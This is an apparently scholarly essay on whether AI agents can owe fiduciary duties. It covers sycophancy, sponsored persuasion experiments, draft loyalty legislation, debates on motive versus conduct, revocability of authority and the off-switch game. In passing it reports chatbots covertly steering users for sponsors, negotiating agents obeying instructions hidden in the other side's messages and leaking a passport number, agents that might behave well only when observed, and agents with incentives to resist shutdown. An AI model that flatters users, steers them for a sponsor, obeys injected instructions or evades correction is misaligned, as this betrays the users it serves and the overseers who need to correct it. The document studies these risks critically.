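The savings developer could eliminate the conflict over advertising by charging the teacher a flat fee and dropping the advertisements. It would still want her to renew, so some conflict would remain. To neutralise the rest, it could withhold engagement figures from the staff who train the agent, have outsiders check whether the training serves users' interests, and record why it chose one version over another.

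Lange doubts that neutralising a conflict of interest will work as well for a commercial assistant as it does for a financial adviser. A firm can separate an adviser's commission from her advice. But a commercial assistant may be trained to increase engagement, and physically separating the two teams doesn't change what the training rewards. If no one can separate the assistant's advice from the pursuit of engagement, the developer has to stop, though Lange doesn't say exactly what. The more reasonable reading is that the developer must stop training on engagement, and withdraw the product only if it can't run it without that training.

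### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot too flattering.

Lange argues that the training behind sycophancy breaches the duty of loyalty and the flattery itself breaches the duty of candour. He thinks a warning at sign-up would do little good, because people forget it or assume the praise they are getting now is the exception.

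A developer can train a sycophantic assistant without being disloyal. Lange himself says that this kind of training produces sycophancy whatever the developer's revenue model, so even a charity with nothing to sell could do it by accident, through carelessness. By Lange's account of satisfaction ratings, a developer is disloyal when it knows about the problem and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement.

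Fixing the flattery can conflict with the duty of good faith. Some users like being flattered, and a developer that makes its assistant blunter for their own good is doing roughly what Lange's well-meaning developer did. The duty of care might require the change, but the duty of good faith might forbid imposing it. Lange would probably say that evidence of accumulating harm justifies the change, and he wants independent reviewers to check how the developer distinguishes harm from mere preference. That is sensible, but it means the four duties don't settle the matter by themselves.

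### Information fiduciaries and their critics

Lange builds on an older proposal about technology companies. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the American constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin argued that many online companies resemble doctors and lawyers, because they collect sensitive information from people who depend on them and can't see what they do with it. He wanted the law to stop companies from using the information against those people. He also used the comparison to address whether such a law would violate the companies' freedom of speech. A state can forbid a lawyer to reveal her client's secrets without violating hers, so perhaps it can restrict what a company does with its users' data.

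Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and the legal scholar David Pozen criticized the proposal in 2019. Lange picks out three of their objections. First, the conflict of interest is structural, because a company that depends on targeted advertising makes its money by doing what loyalty would forbid, and its directors answer to shareholders. Second, nobody has a good way to enforce a duty of loyalty across a platform with a vast number of users. Third, the fiduciary label might make companies look trustworthy enough to discourage governments from taking stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

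Balkin replied in 2020 that directors' duties to shareholders have never allowed them to break the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to pursue profit within its limits, as they already do with safety and tax law. He also said that he had never offered fiduciary duties as a substitute for competition law. He seems right about directors, but a company whose revenue depends on advertising would still have an incentive to read its duty as narrowly as possible.

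Lange responds with a more limited proposal, which applies the duties only to assistants that people use over a long period, not to platforms in general. His remedies are changes inside the company, and he wants them alongside regulation and competition policy. The narrower scope helps with the worry that the model stretches too far, because an assistant that manages someone's savings resembles an adviser much more than a search engine does. The proposal helps less with enforcement, since a company could create the separate teams and the audit trail and go on as before. Lange lists this among the ways developers might misuse his proposal.

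Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, makes a similar case for "digital fiduciaries". He says the duties come from human-like design that signals understanding or competence to advise, and he contrasts this with Balkin's emphasis on data. He answers the objection that a tool can't be loyal by saying that the duties can bind the companies that make it. A fiduciary assistant would have to disclose a serious conflict, remove it or decline to help. For example, if a user asked for advice about a small-business loan, an assistant whose owner had taken money from payday lenders would have to tell the user about that money. Unlike Lange, Erickson treats these as parallel options and relies heavily on disclosure.

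### What happens when a sponsor pays

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) suggests that disclosure has little effect. In its experiment, 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a real catalogue and chose one book to receive. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

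Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| What participants used | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
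| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The warning and labels together made no statistically significant difference. Only 22.3% of people whose chatbot was instructed to persuade but had no labels reported noticing any bias. The five models did not differ significantly.

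Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Those the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept their books fell by about five percentage points. So the chatbot changed many people's choices without leaving most of them feeling worse off. A rule that required proof of harm would be hard to apply here, but Lange's rule would not, because whoever instructed the chatbot was plainly serving a sponsor.

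The result shows how far a company could steer its users, but not whether any company does, because the researchers wrote the instructions. The choice also involved only a free e-book, so the result may not hold for more important decisions, such as choosing a pension. The researchers didn't test whether assistants favour their own developer's products without being told to.

Users may have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens (a couple of dozen words) removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The paper does not consider such prompts a solution in those cases. The defence also depends on the user suspecting something, and most of Salvi's participants suspected nothing. It would help the teacher even less, because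 she looks at her agent's work only once a month.

### From a duty to a statute

*Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), also argues that disclosure is not enough, because a user may never see the options that an agent passed over. Its main example is Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent that buys goods from other shops without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon made it part of a wider shopping assistant in May 2026. According to the brief, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. This is evidence of a motive to steer customers, but the brief doesn't claim to have found the agent doing so.

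Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose a duty of loyalty on both developers and deployers, the companies that provide an agent to users. These companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and they could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They would need informed consent to use a user's data for anything beyond the user's instructions. They would also need the user's approval before some high-stakes actions.

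According to the brief, judges probably won't create this duty on their own. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so software can't be a legal agent. The company is unlikely to count as the user's agent either, because a principal must have direct control over what her agent does, and users have no such control over the company. Lange's argument doesn't depend on agency law, so these points don't refute it, but they suggest that users would be unwise to wait for a court to accept it.

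The brief therefore recommends that Congress act, starting with health care and finance. Professionals there already owe duties to patients and clients that coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them, which supports Balkin on that point. The brief also concedes to Khan and Pozen that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users rarely see a breach and each usually loses little.

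Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill in June 2026 and introduced it in Congress on 21 July as the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act. It would make large online platforms open their services to agents that users choose. In return, the agents would have to meet duties that a summary from Warner's office (2026) describes as "a duty of loyalty to their user".

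The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office, sets out an agent's duties without using the word "loyalty". An agent must not handle a user's affairs in a way that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", causes her foreseeable harm, or goes against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must also act with ordinary prudence, keep records she can see, and not use her data for advertising. She can't waive any of these duties by accepting terms of service.

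The wording about benefit is odd because it puts the duty not to profit on the software rather than on the developer. If the teacher's agent steers her into a fund that pays a commission, the money goes to the developer. The clauses on harm and expectations might cover this, but she would have to rely on them in a case that fiduciary law addresses with a rule against self-dealing. The draft does require providers to take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents comply, and it holds them responsible for a pattern of violations. The FTC would enforce the Act and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

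The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), a Senate bill from May, would put the duty on companies. It would forbid them to design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". It defines those interests as the ones affected when a user entrusts a company with data, labour or attention, so it seems to cover a developer that profits from keeping people talking. Companies whose chatbots offer companionship or hold long human-like conversations would also have to detect and prevent emotional dependence. The bill covers chatbots whether or not they can act for the user.

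Legislators in the state had considered a similar duty in 2025. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) that such measures were too sweeping. It preferred narrower rules, such as clear disclosures and limits on reward systems that encourage people to spend longer online. A rule about reward systems would not cover a savings agent that favors funds with commissions, and a legislature can't list every such case in advance, though narrow rules do tell companies more precisely what to do.

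### The right to sell the bond

Suppose Congress passes a law like Warner's and the savings developer obeys it completely, taking no commissions and training the agent only on what benefits its users. The teacher types "tidy up my account", and the agent sells a bond she meant to keep. She may have a complaint under the duty of care, but the developer's duties don't determine whether the agent had the right to sell the bond or whether she has to honour the sale.

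According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner's bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authority. The firm gives the example of someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected.

Lange comes nearest to a theory of authority when he discusses good faith. He says that a user who signs up gives the developer limited authority to revise the assistant, and that the developer can exceed this authority even when it is right about what would be good for the user. This is close to a consent theory in which the user's agreement grants a power and fiduciary duties limit it. But it concerns the developer's authority over its own product. It doesn't explain what entitles the agent to decide for the teacher, let alone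 for somebody who never signed up.

Lange limits his argument to people who use an assistant voluntarily, and leaves open cases where an employer or institution imposes one. If the teacher has dementia and her care home installs the agent, the developer might owe her all four duties. But the home would still need some right to put the agent in charge of her money, and the developer's loyalty to her can't give it that right.

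## Whether software can be loyal

Senator Warner's draft bill forbids the agent itself to profit at its user's expense, which assumes that software can keep or break a duty of loyalty. *The Loyalties of Fiduciary Law* (Gold, 2013) reports that most scholars treat loyalty as fundamental to fiduciary relationships but disagree about the minimum it requires, even for people. Some think it requires at least avoiding conflicts of interest, while others think it requires doing what one believes is best for the beneficiary. A program might meet the first requirement by having nothing to gain, but it could meet the second only if it has beliefs or something close enough to them.

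### Motive or conduct

The critics Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob tie loyalty to motive. In *Fiduciary Political Theory*, they claim that fiduciary norms combine three features that no other legal norms combine.

First, fiduciary duties govern how a person deliberates as well as how she behaves. Suppose a surgeon dislikes a patient and is fully committed to cutting the wrong tendon during his operation. If she writes the plan in her notebook but goes no further, she has almost certainly committed no crime, because criminal law treats this as mere preparation. But Leib and Galoob think she has already betrayed the patient if she owes him a fiduciary duty.

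Second, a fiduciary must act for the right reasons. They give the example of a man who looks after a beneficiary's affairs well because both belong to the same demanding religion. They argue that he is loyal to the religion and only happens to serve the beneficiary, even if he does everything a loyal fiduciary would.

Third, a fiduciary must watch for changes in the beneficiary's interests and respond to them. Suppose a researcher who tests people for malaria could easily check the same samples for schistosomiasis, another parasitic disease, but doesn't because she would have to treat any cases she found. Leib and Galoob think this would probably breach a fiduciary duty, even though the study concerns only malaria.

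Loyalty, on this account, does not require warm feelings. A bored lawyer who is going through the motions can be loyal, as long as her client's interests count in her reasoning because they are the client's.

Criddle and Fox-Decent, whose theory derives a state's authority from its duty to its people, answer in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* that a fiduciary's motives are irrelevant in law. If the religious adviser does his job with due regard for the beneficiary's interests, no court will care whether he acts out of solidarity, fear of a lawsuit or hope of heaven. Their main evidence is two strict rules. A fiduciary may not enter a transaction in which she has a personal interest unless the beneficiary consents, and she must hand over any unauthorised profit. She can break either rule in good faith. A trustee who buys a house from the trust without the beneficiaries' consent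 is in breach even if she pays a generous price and sincerely believes that the sale helps them. Criddle and Fox-Decent add that courts can coerce conduct but not virtue, so a legal duty to have the right motives would make little sense.

The strict rules show that good motives don't excuse a breach, but they leave open whether bad motives can amount to one. Leib and Galoob say only that the right reasons are necessary for loyalty, not that they are sufficient. Their view also has some support in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), where the Delaware Supreme Court said that a fiduciary may fail to act in good faith by intentionally pursuing a purpose other than the company's best interests. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that motives are irrelevant, although a judge would still have to infer the purpose from what the director did.

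Criddle and Fox-Decent disagree with Leib and Galoob less than it seems, because they agree that a fiduciary must deliberate. For Criddle and Fox-Decent, she has to work out what the problem is, weigh the permissible options and have an objectively reasonable case for her choice. They want reasons that somebody else can inspect and test, while Leib and Galoob want to know whether those reasons actually moved her. The difference rarely matters with a human trustee, because one who reasons badly about a beneficiary's interests usually ends up doing something that a court can see.

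*Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (Galoob and Leib, 2018) opens with the case of Fassihi, who might count as disloyal on both views. As sales director of a small software distributor, he urged his colleague to drive a hard bargain with the company's main supplier, which was plausibly good advice. Meanwhile, he was secretly urging the supplier to drop the company and had proposed setting up his own business to sell the supplier's products. On the inward view, his advice was treacherous because of why he gave it. Hiding his conflict of interest is enough to make him disloyal on the outward view.

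### The hedge fund run by software

The example closest to an AI agent is a hedge fund that Galoob and Leib imagined before either of these articles appeared. Its managers charge a fixed fee of 2% plus 20% of the fund's profits. They have no conflict of interest and take nothing beyond the fee, and the investors earn a substantial return. But the managers' proprietary software makes all the trading decisions at random. Galoob and Leib think that the managers have been disloyal and that a court could make them give up their fee, the standard remedy for disloyalty.

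Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that they know of no actual case with such facts, although high-frequency traders have used algorithms for years. They think the example shows only that Galoob and Leib's idea of loyalty differs from the law's.

Their retelling leaves out the crucial detail that the software chose at random. Galoob and Leib had also described a trustee who knows which of three options is best for her beneficiary but throws a dart to decide, and happens to hit the right one. They say she is disloyal because the beneficiary's interests had no influence on her choice. The investors' interests likewise had no influence on the fund's investments. If the software had chosen investments by estimating what risks the investors could bear, the example would give us no reason to call the managers disloyal. The example is an objection to ignoring people's interests, which software and humans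 can both do. The fiduciaries in it are the managers, and Galoob and Leib don't ask whether the software itself is loyal.

Criddle and Fox-Decent could condemn the managers too, because investing at random is not the careful process they think the duty of care requires. But the remedy depends on whether the managers were careless or disloyal. These investors made money, so a claim for careless management would probably recover little, while a finding of disloyalty could cost the managers their whole fee. Galoob and Leib's verdict of disloyalty seems better here, because the managers took the investors' money for exercising judgement and never exercised it.

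### What to look for in an AI agent

On the outward view, the savings agent's loyalty depends on what it does and whether its decisions stand up to review. An auditor can check whether it bought funds that pay the developer a commission, whether it told the teacher about them, and whether there was good reason to sell the bond. She does not have to decide whether the agent has motives. If the agent writes an explanation, she can judge it on its merits, as a court would judge a trustee's, even if the explanation played no part in causing the sale.

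On the inward view, software that doesn't deliberate or commit itself to anybody can't be loyal, however well it behaves. Someone who thinks AI agents are like this should put the duty on the developer, as Lange does, and treat the agent as equipment. But if an agent does something close enough to deliberating, we have to examine how it reaches its decisions to judge whether it is loyal.

A tester can carry out part of that examination by changing the teacher's circumstances and rerunning the agent's decision, which is impossible with a human trustee. This tests whether her interests influence the agent and whether it would respond if they changed. If she suddenly needs cash for an operation and the agent still recommends a ten-year bond, something is wrong.

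It is much harder to tell whether the agent gives weight to the teacher's interests because they are hers. An agent might serve her only because good service keeps her subscribed, and it would behave like a loyal agent for as long as serving her had that effect. Every trained system serves users because training rewarded it for doing so, but that alone does not seem to rule out loyalty. The bored lawyer works for her salary, and Galoob and Leib still count her as loyal. The worrying case is an agent that would drop the teacher's interests once serving them was no longer profitable.

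### Designing a fiduciary system

Engineers have to build systems before this dispute is settled. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, largely avoid it by defining a fiduciary AI as one that upholds the duties its operator owes. They offer a six-step procedure for designing a new system or auditing an existing one. They use "principals" for the people the system must serve, whom this report calls beneficiaries.

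| Step | What the designer must settle | For the savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The sector, its purposes, its roles and its rules | Managing a private person's savings |
| Identification | Whom the system serves, and who comes first | The teacher, even if her daughter gives the instructions |
| Assessment | What those people's best interests are, and how to measure them | Safety, income and access to cash |
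| Aggregation | How to combine interests that conflict | Two grandchildren who share a fund |
| Loyalty | Whether the system is aligned with those interests | No steering towards funds that pay commission |
| Care | How much prudence the context demands | The standard of a competent investor |

The order matters because the first two steps are legal and social questions that a designer has to answer before starting the technical work.

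The third step is the hardest. One approach uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the value of the situation that comes next, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. To make the agent serve the teacher, the designer needs an $r$ that reflects her interests.

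He could infer it from how she has handled her money. But many reward functions would explain the same behaviour, and if she sometimes acts irrationally, her behaviour can't in general reveal the right one. She may have wanted an agent precisely because she handles money badly. He could ask her what she prefers, but people's answers change with the wording of the question. He could measure her well-being, but that depends on many things besides her savings. Benthall and Shekman suggest combining such sources with legal standards where these exist. Trust law, for instance, largely equates a beneficiary's interests with a sound return for the risk taken, so a trustee need not sell shares in a company because one beneficiary objects to its politics.

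They also advise against letting the system learn people's interests while it operates, because it could then manipulate the evidence it learns from. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Leib and Galoob's demand that a fiduciary keep up with changes in the beneficiary's interests. A reward function fixed in January might not suit a woman who fell ill in June. The designer could let the agent take in new facts about her health and bills while somebody else controlled the standard for what counts as good for her, though that person would need to review that standard fairly often.

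Combining people's interests raises problems from voting theory. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings either lets one voter dictate the result, allows only two possible outcomes, or rewards insincere voting. Legal requirements are less strict, and a trustee may treat two grandchildren unequally as long as favouritism and self-interest play no part.

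In the loyalty step, the designer trains the system on the objective from the earlier steps, then adds specific rules, such as collecting no more data than necessary and disclosing possible conflicts. The care step might require the designer to have considered every harm the system could do. Benthall and Shekman invent a social media company, Zmeta, whose lawyers argue that it acted in good faith because people's engagement shows what they want. A court that knew the research on addiction might call that negligent.

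An objective built from the teacher's interests is probably as close as engineering now comes to the inward view, because it makes those interests count in the agent's choices. But the objective only approximates what is good for her, and a trained system may fail to follow even a good objective. Benthall and Shekman say their list of questions is "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law.

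### Five duties as events in a log

A design procedure doesn't show how agents behave in practice. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) built SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test in which an AI agent negotiates on someone's behalf over things like refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales. Software following fixed rules plays both the person the agent represents and the other side, so every agent faces the same opponent.

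The agent's instructions include a price it may accept on its own and a worse price it must never go below. Between the two, it has to ask first. The instructions also contain private facts, some of which would help the other side. Liu turns each of five duties from American agency law into something a program can look for in the negotiation record.

| Duty | What the program looks for | Part of the main score? |
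|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | A deal worse than the person's current limit | Yes |
| Obedience | A deal in the ask-first range, or the release of a protected document, without approval | Yes |
| Confidentiality | Disclosure of a sensitive fact, a bargaining weakness or the limit | Yes |
| Candour | A request to approve an amount that the other side hasn't offered | No |
| Diligence | Whether the agent escalates when an institution stonewalls | No |

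The main score, "faithful success", is the share of negotiations in which the agent reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes to walk away, and breaches none of the first three duties.

The test has 252 situations, each played under seven tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. Liu held some back for development and ran 17 open-weight models, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss, on the other 1,435. Their faithful success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based program, written partly with knowledge of how the test generates its scenarios, reached 92%.

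Of the deals the models made, 48% involved at least one breach. For most models, the most common failure was revealing the limit, which they did in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one negotiation, the best-scoring model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, sought a credit from an internet company that had offered $140. It asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint unless the parties could agree "at or above $145", and it got $145. When Liu added a sentence to the rule-based program's messages that disclosed the limit, the program lost everything it had been gaining above that limit.

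Other results bear on Leib and Galoob's third feature. In 30% of the situations, the simulated person tightens the limit partway through. Of the deals that models made after such a change, 13% satisfied only the old limit. When the other side hid instructions in its messages, the models followed them in 5% to 57% of negotiations. One model gave away a passport number and home address in response to a fake compliance check. An agent that does this can hardly be said to keep its user's interests steadily in view.

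Telling an agent to be loyal doesn't seem to help much. Liu tested remedies on only one model, and adding a checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference to faithful success. Code that blocked unauthorised commitments stopped nearly all unauthorised deals, but the model still disclosed secrets because the code didn't check its messages.

These scores are probably weak evidence about the most capable agents of 2026. Liu did not test frontier models that are available only through their developers' services, and ran the tested models with extended reasoning off or set low. The opponent is also harsher than most AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

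The measure of loyalty is also narrow, since an agent in this test is "loyal" if it doesn't accept a deal below the limit. No sponsor pays the agent and no developer earns a commission, so it faces nothing like the conflict that worries Lange. A model could score well on this test and still steer the teacher towards whichever fund paid its developer most.

### Loyalty when nobody is checking

The most faithful negotiator in Liu's study was a program that followed a few fixed rules. This is not surprising if loyalty is judged by outward conduct. The program asked when it had to and kept the secrets it was given, which may be all that a refund dispute requires. But Leib and Galoob could hardly call it loyal, because it had no commitment to its user.

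This matters more for an agent with wide discretion. Leib and Galoob borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that someone who would desert you in bad times isn't your friend, even if the bad times never come. By the same reasoning, an agent that serves the teacher only because someone reviews its records is already disloyal, although the records contain no breach. Criddle and Fox-Decent would say it hasn't wronged anyone yet. They may be right about liability, but the teacher would be foolish to give such an agent her password and stop checking her statements.

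A low score on a test like Liu's is therefore more informative than a high one. An agent that gives away a passport number in a simulation will quite likely do it in a real negotiation, but one that keeps the number secret has shown only that it can do so while a program logs every step. Liu's design provides somewhat more evidence because it compares behaviour in the same situation under different tactics, and a tester could likewise vary whether the agent has reason to think anyone is watching. But if the agent can recognise the test, its good behaviour in both versions proves little, which is a problem for evaluations in general.

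Courts have long had a similar problem with trustees. In *Bray v. Ford*, an English case that Galoob and Leib quote, Lord Herschell said that the strict rule against conflicts of interest is based on the danger that, human nature being what it is, a fiduciary will be swayed by interest rather than duty, and not on morality. Judges couldn't see trustees' motives, so they banned the situations in which a bad motive would do the most damage. A developer can do much the same for the savings agent by keeping commissions and engagement out of its training, without first settling whether software can be loyal. That would not have protected the passport number, which the model disclosed although no payment was involved.

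## Whether the authority must be revocable, and by whom

Because judges could not see a trustee's motives, they banned conflicts of interest, and they could also remove him. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* treats something like this power of removal as part of the fiduciary idea itself. Rost says that people need not choose their fiduciary, but the fiduciary must act in their interest and the arrangement must "remain revocable". An arrangement is revocable if someone entitled to do so can end or narrow the fiduciary's power. If Rost is right, an AI system that nobody could dismiss would have no fiduciary authority, however well it served people.

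### What Fox-Decent requires

Rost presents revocability as a feature of the theory that Fox-Decent developed, alone and with Criddle, but cites no passage to support this. In *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, Criddle and Fox-Decent judge legitimacy by whether the state acts on behalf of everyone under its power. This test doesn't mention revocability, and a ruler whom nobody can remove might pass it. They do say that a fiduciary must take the beneficiary's views into account, but a guardian can do that even when the ward has no power to dismiss him.

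Some of Fox-Decent and Criddle's arguments suggest that authority need not be revocable by the people affected. They treat an occupying army as a trustee of the people whose territory it holds, although those people did not appoint the army and can't send it home. They also derive the state's duty from its assumption of powers that people cannot resist. That would be an odd starting point if people had to be able to take those powers back. In Opinio Juris' *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens* (2009), the fiduciary principle itself "authorizes the state to secure legal order", so on that account the people have not granted any authority that they could withdraw.

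The theory makes authority conditional. According to William & Mary Law School's *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, a summary of Criddle and Fox-Decent's book, a state's claim to sovereignty depends on its compliance with certain obligations, including the bans on torture and military aggression. This is close to revocability, but it doesn't specify who can revoke the authority. A licence that lapses on the holder's seventieth birthday is conditional, but it is revocable only if someone, such as a magistrate, can take it away. A state that tortures people may lose its claim to authority and still keep its police, so the theory needs someone with the right to act on that loss.

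Rost's claim works better as an inference from the theory than as a report of it. Criddle and Fox-Decent rest their theory partly on non-domination, which rules out unchecked power. Courts can check an official by annulling her decisions, but if nobody can remove her, she can keep making new ones. So their principle seems to require that someone be able to end or narrow her power, though it doesn't obviously require that this person be the beneficiary.

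### Who can end the power

In private law, whether authority must be revocable, and by whom, depends on the relationship. The table shows the usual rules in England and most of the United States, though details vary, along with John Locke's view of government.

| Relation | Who can end the fiduciary's power | Can the beneficiary end it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The principal, at any time | Yes, if she is also the principal |
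| Revocable trust | The settlor | Only if she is also the settlor |
| Irrevocable trust | A court, by removing the trustee; sometimes all the beneficiaries together | Usually not |
| Guardianship | A court | No, though the ward can apply to the court |
| Directorship | The shareholders, by vote | No, if the company is the beneficiary |
| Government, for Locke | The people, once the government has betrayed its trust | Yes, but only as a body |

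A principal can dismiss her agent even if she promised to keep him for a year. She may owe him damages, but he has no authority to go on selling her bonds. A well-known exception is the borrower who gives a lender the power to sell her house if she stops paying. She can't take that power back, because she gave it to protect the lender. This exception supports Rost's argument, because the lender holds the power for his own benefit and it is therefore not a fiduciary power.

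Agency traditionally ended when the principal lost mental capacity, which was when many people most needed an agent. Legislatures therefore created powers of attorney that continue after that point. If the retired teacher gave her daughter such a power before developing dementia, she may no longer be able to dismiss her daughter as agent, and a court would have to do it for her.

Someone who sets up an irrevocable trust gives up the right to undo it. The beneficiaries can still ask a court to replace a bad trustee, and the court decides mainly on the basis of their welfare. Under English law, they can also end the trust if they are all competent adults and together own everything in it. The rule comes from *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), in which a man of 21 obtained shares that trustees were supposed to keep until he was 25 under the terms of a will. American courts usually won't let beneficiaries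 end a trust this way if doing so would defeat one of its main purposes.

Charities give beneficiaries the least power to revoke trustees' authority. The dental charity that Miller and Gold describe has no particular beneficiary who could hold that power, so a court has to remove bad trustees, typically at the attorney general's request.

Locke comes closest to what Rost has in mind. According to Mack's *The Essential John Locke* (2022), Locke wrote most of the *Two Treatises of Government* in the early 1680s to support his patron Lord Shaftesbury's attempts to check Charles II's power. It appeared in 1689, when readers took it as a justification for deposing Charles's successor, James II.

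In section 149 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke calls the legislature's power fiduciary and says that the people keep a supreme power to remove or alter the legislature when they find it acting against its trust. He argues in sections 221 and 222 that legislators who try to seize the people's property or enslave them forfeit their power, which returns to the people, who may then set up a new legislature. In section 240, he says that the people should judge whether their rulers have broken their trust, because whoever appoints a deputy must "have still a power to discard him" when he fails.

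In Locke's theory, the people are therefore more than beneficiaries, because they appointed the government. This lets them discard it, much as a principal may dismiss an agent, though Locke expects them to wait for a breach of trust. Fox-Decent designed his theory not to depend on such an appointment, so he can't use Locke's reason for revocability. Rost seems to have combined Fox-Decent's account of where authority comes from with Locke's account of how it ends.

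So fiduciary authority doesn't always require that the beneficiary be able to revoke it. A ward can't dismiss her guardian, and most people with an interest in a trust can't dismiss the trustee on their own. But in every row of the table, somebody other than the fiduciary can end the power or give it to someone else, at least if the fiduciary abuses it. This weaker condition looks general enough to count as part of the model. It would let a court or a daughter hold the right to stop the savings agent once the teacher no longer can, but it would exclude an AI ruler that answered to nobody.

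### The right, the ability and the cost

A right to end the agent's power won't help the teacher much if she has no practical way to stop the agent, or if stopping it would be so much trouble or expense that she wouldn't do it.

Suppose a user signs a form withdrawing an AI agent's authority over her savings. The agent still has her passwords, and nobody has told the bank. In agency law, a bank that has dealt with an agent and doesn't know of his dismissal can often hold the principal to what he does next. It is unclear how courts would apply this to software, but they might well bind her to trades she had tried to prevent. The developer, by contrast, can stop the agent within minutes, whether or not it has any right to decide what happens to her savings.

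Even if everything works, a user's right to leave protects her only against losses larger than the cost of switching. If moving to another service would cost her $600 in fees and lost weekends, the developer can raise its charges or let the agent's advice get worse by almost that much before she gains anything by leaving.

Dependence on an agent can make its authority harder to revoke, or even impossible to revoke in practice, while leaving the right to revoke it intact. A town council might let an AI agent run the water supply and reserve the right to end the arrangement by a simple vote. In the first year, the engineers who used to run the pumps still work for the council, so ending the arrangement would mean a difficult fortnight. Ten years later, the engineers have retired and their manuals describe pumps that the agent has since replaced. The council can still vote to end the arrangement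 under the same rules, but switching the agent off would leave the town without running water. This can happen even if the agent never resisted or deceived anybody.

Rost argues that a formal power to override a system is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. To keep that capacity, a council would have to continue paying some engineers, and perhaps make them run the pumps without the agent for a week every year. That would use up some of the money the agent was supposed to save, which is presumably why a council under pressure would stop doing it.

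Keeping people uninformed can have a similar effect. The legal scholar Bridget Crawford, whose abstract appears in LexBlog's *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (2026), notes the spread of silent trusts, which limit what beneficiaries know. A beneficiary who has never heard of the trust may have the right to ask for the trustee's removal but not know to use it. The next section discusses how people find out that it is time to revoke authority.

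### The off-switch game

The council's agent did nothing to prevent its own removal. A more capable agent might resist, because it can't do its task once someone has switched it off. AI researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with people who correct it or shut it down, even if it has an incentive not to.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent would have a reason of its own to leave its off switch working. In the model, one robot aims to do what is good for one human but isn't certain what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; tell her what it intends and wait for her answer; or switch itself off. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

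Let $U$ be the value of the action to the human, and $\pi(U)$ the probability that she lets it go ahead. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

which is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative. If the human allows the action exactly when it is good for her, $\Delta$ can't be negative, because the good actions still happen and she stops the bad ones. The robot gains by treating her decision as information about what she wants.

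Suppose the teacher's agent is considering moving her savings into a bond fund. It estimates that the move is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, perhaps because she might need the cash for an operation. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 8 if she never makes mistakes, because she would allow the good move and stop the bad one.

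If she makes the wrong decision at rate $e$, whichever way the truth lies, waiting is worth

$$0.8(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.2e\times 20 \;=\; 8-12e$$

This is more than 4 only if $e$ is below 1/3. An agent that cares only about her interests will therefore do better by leaving the decision to her, even if she is wrong quite often.

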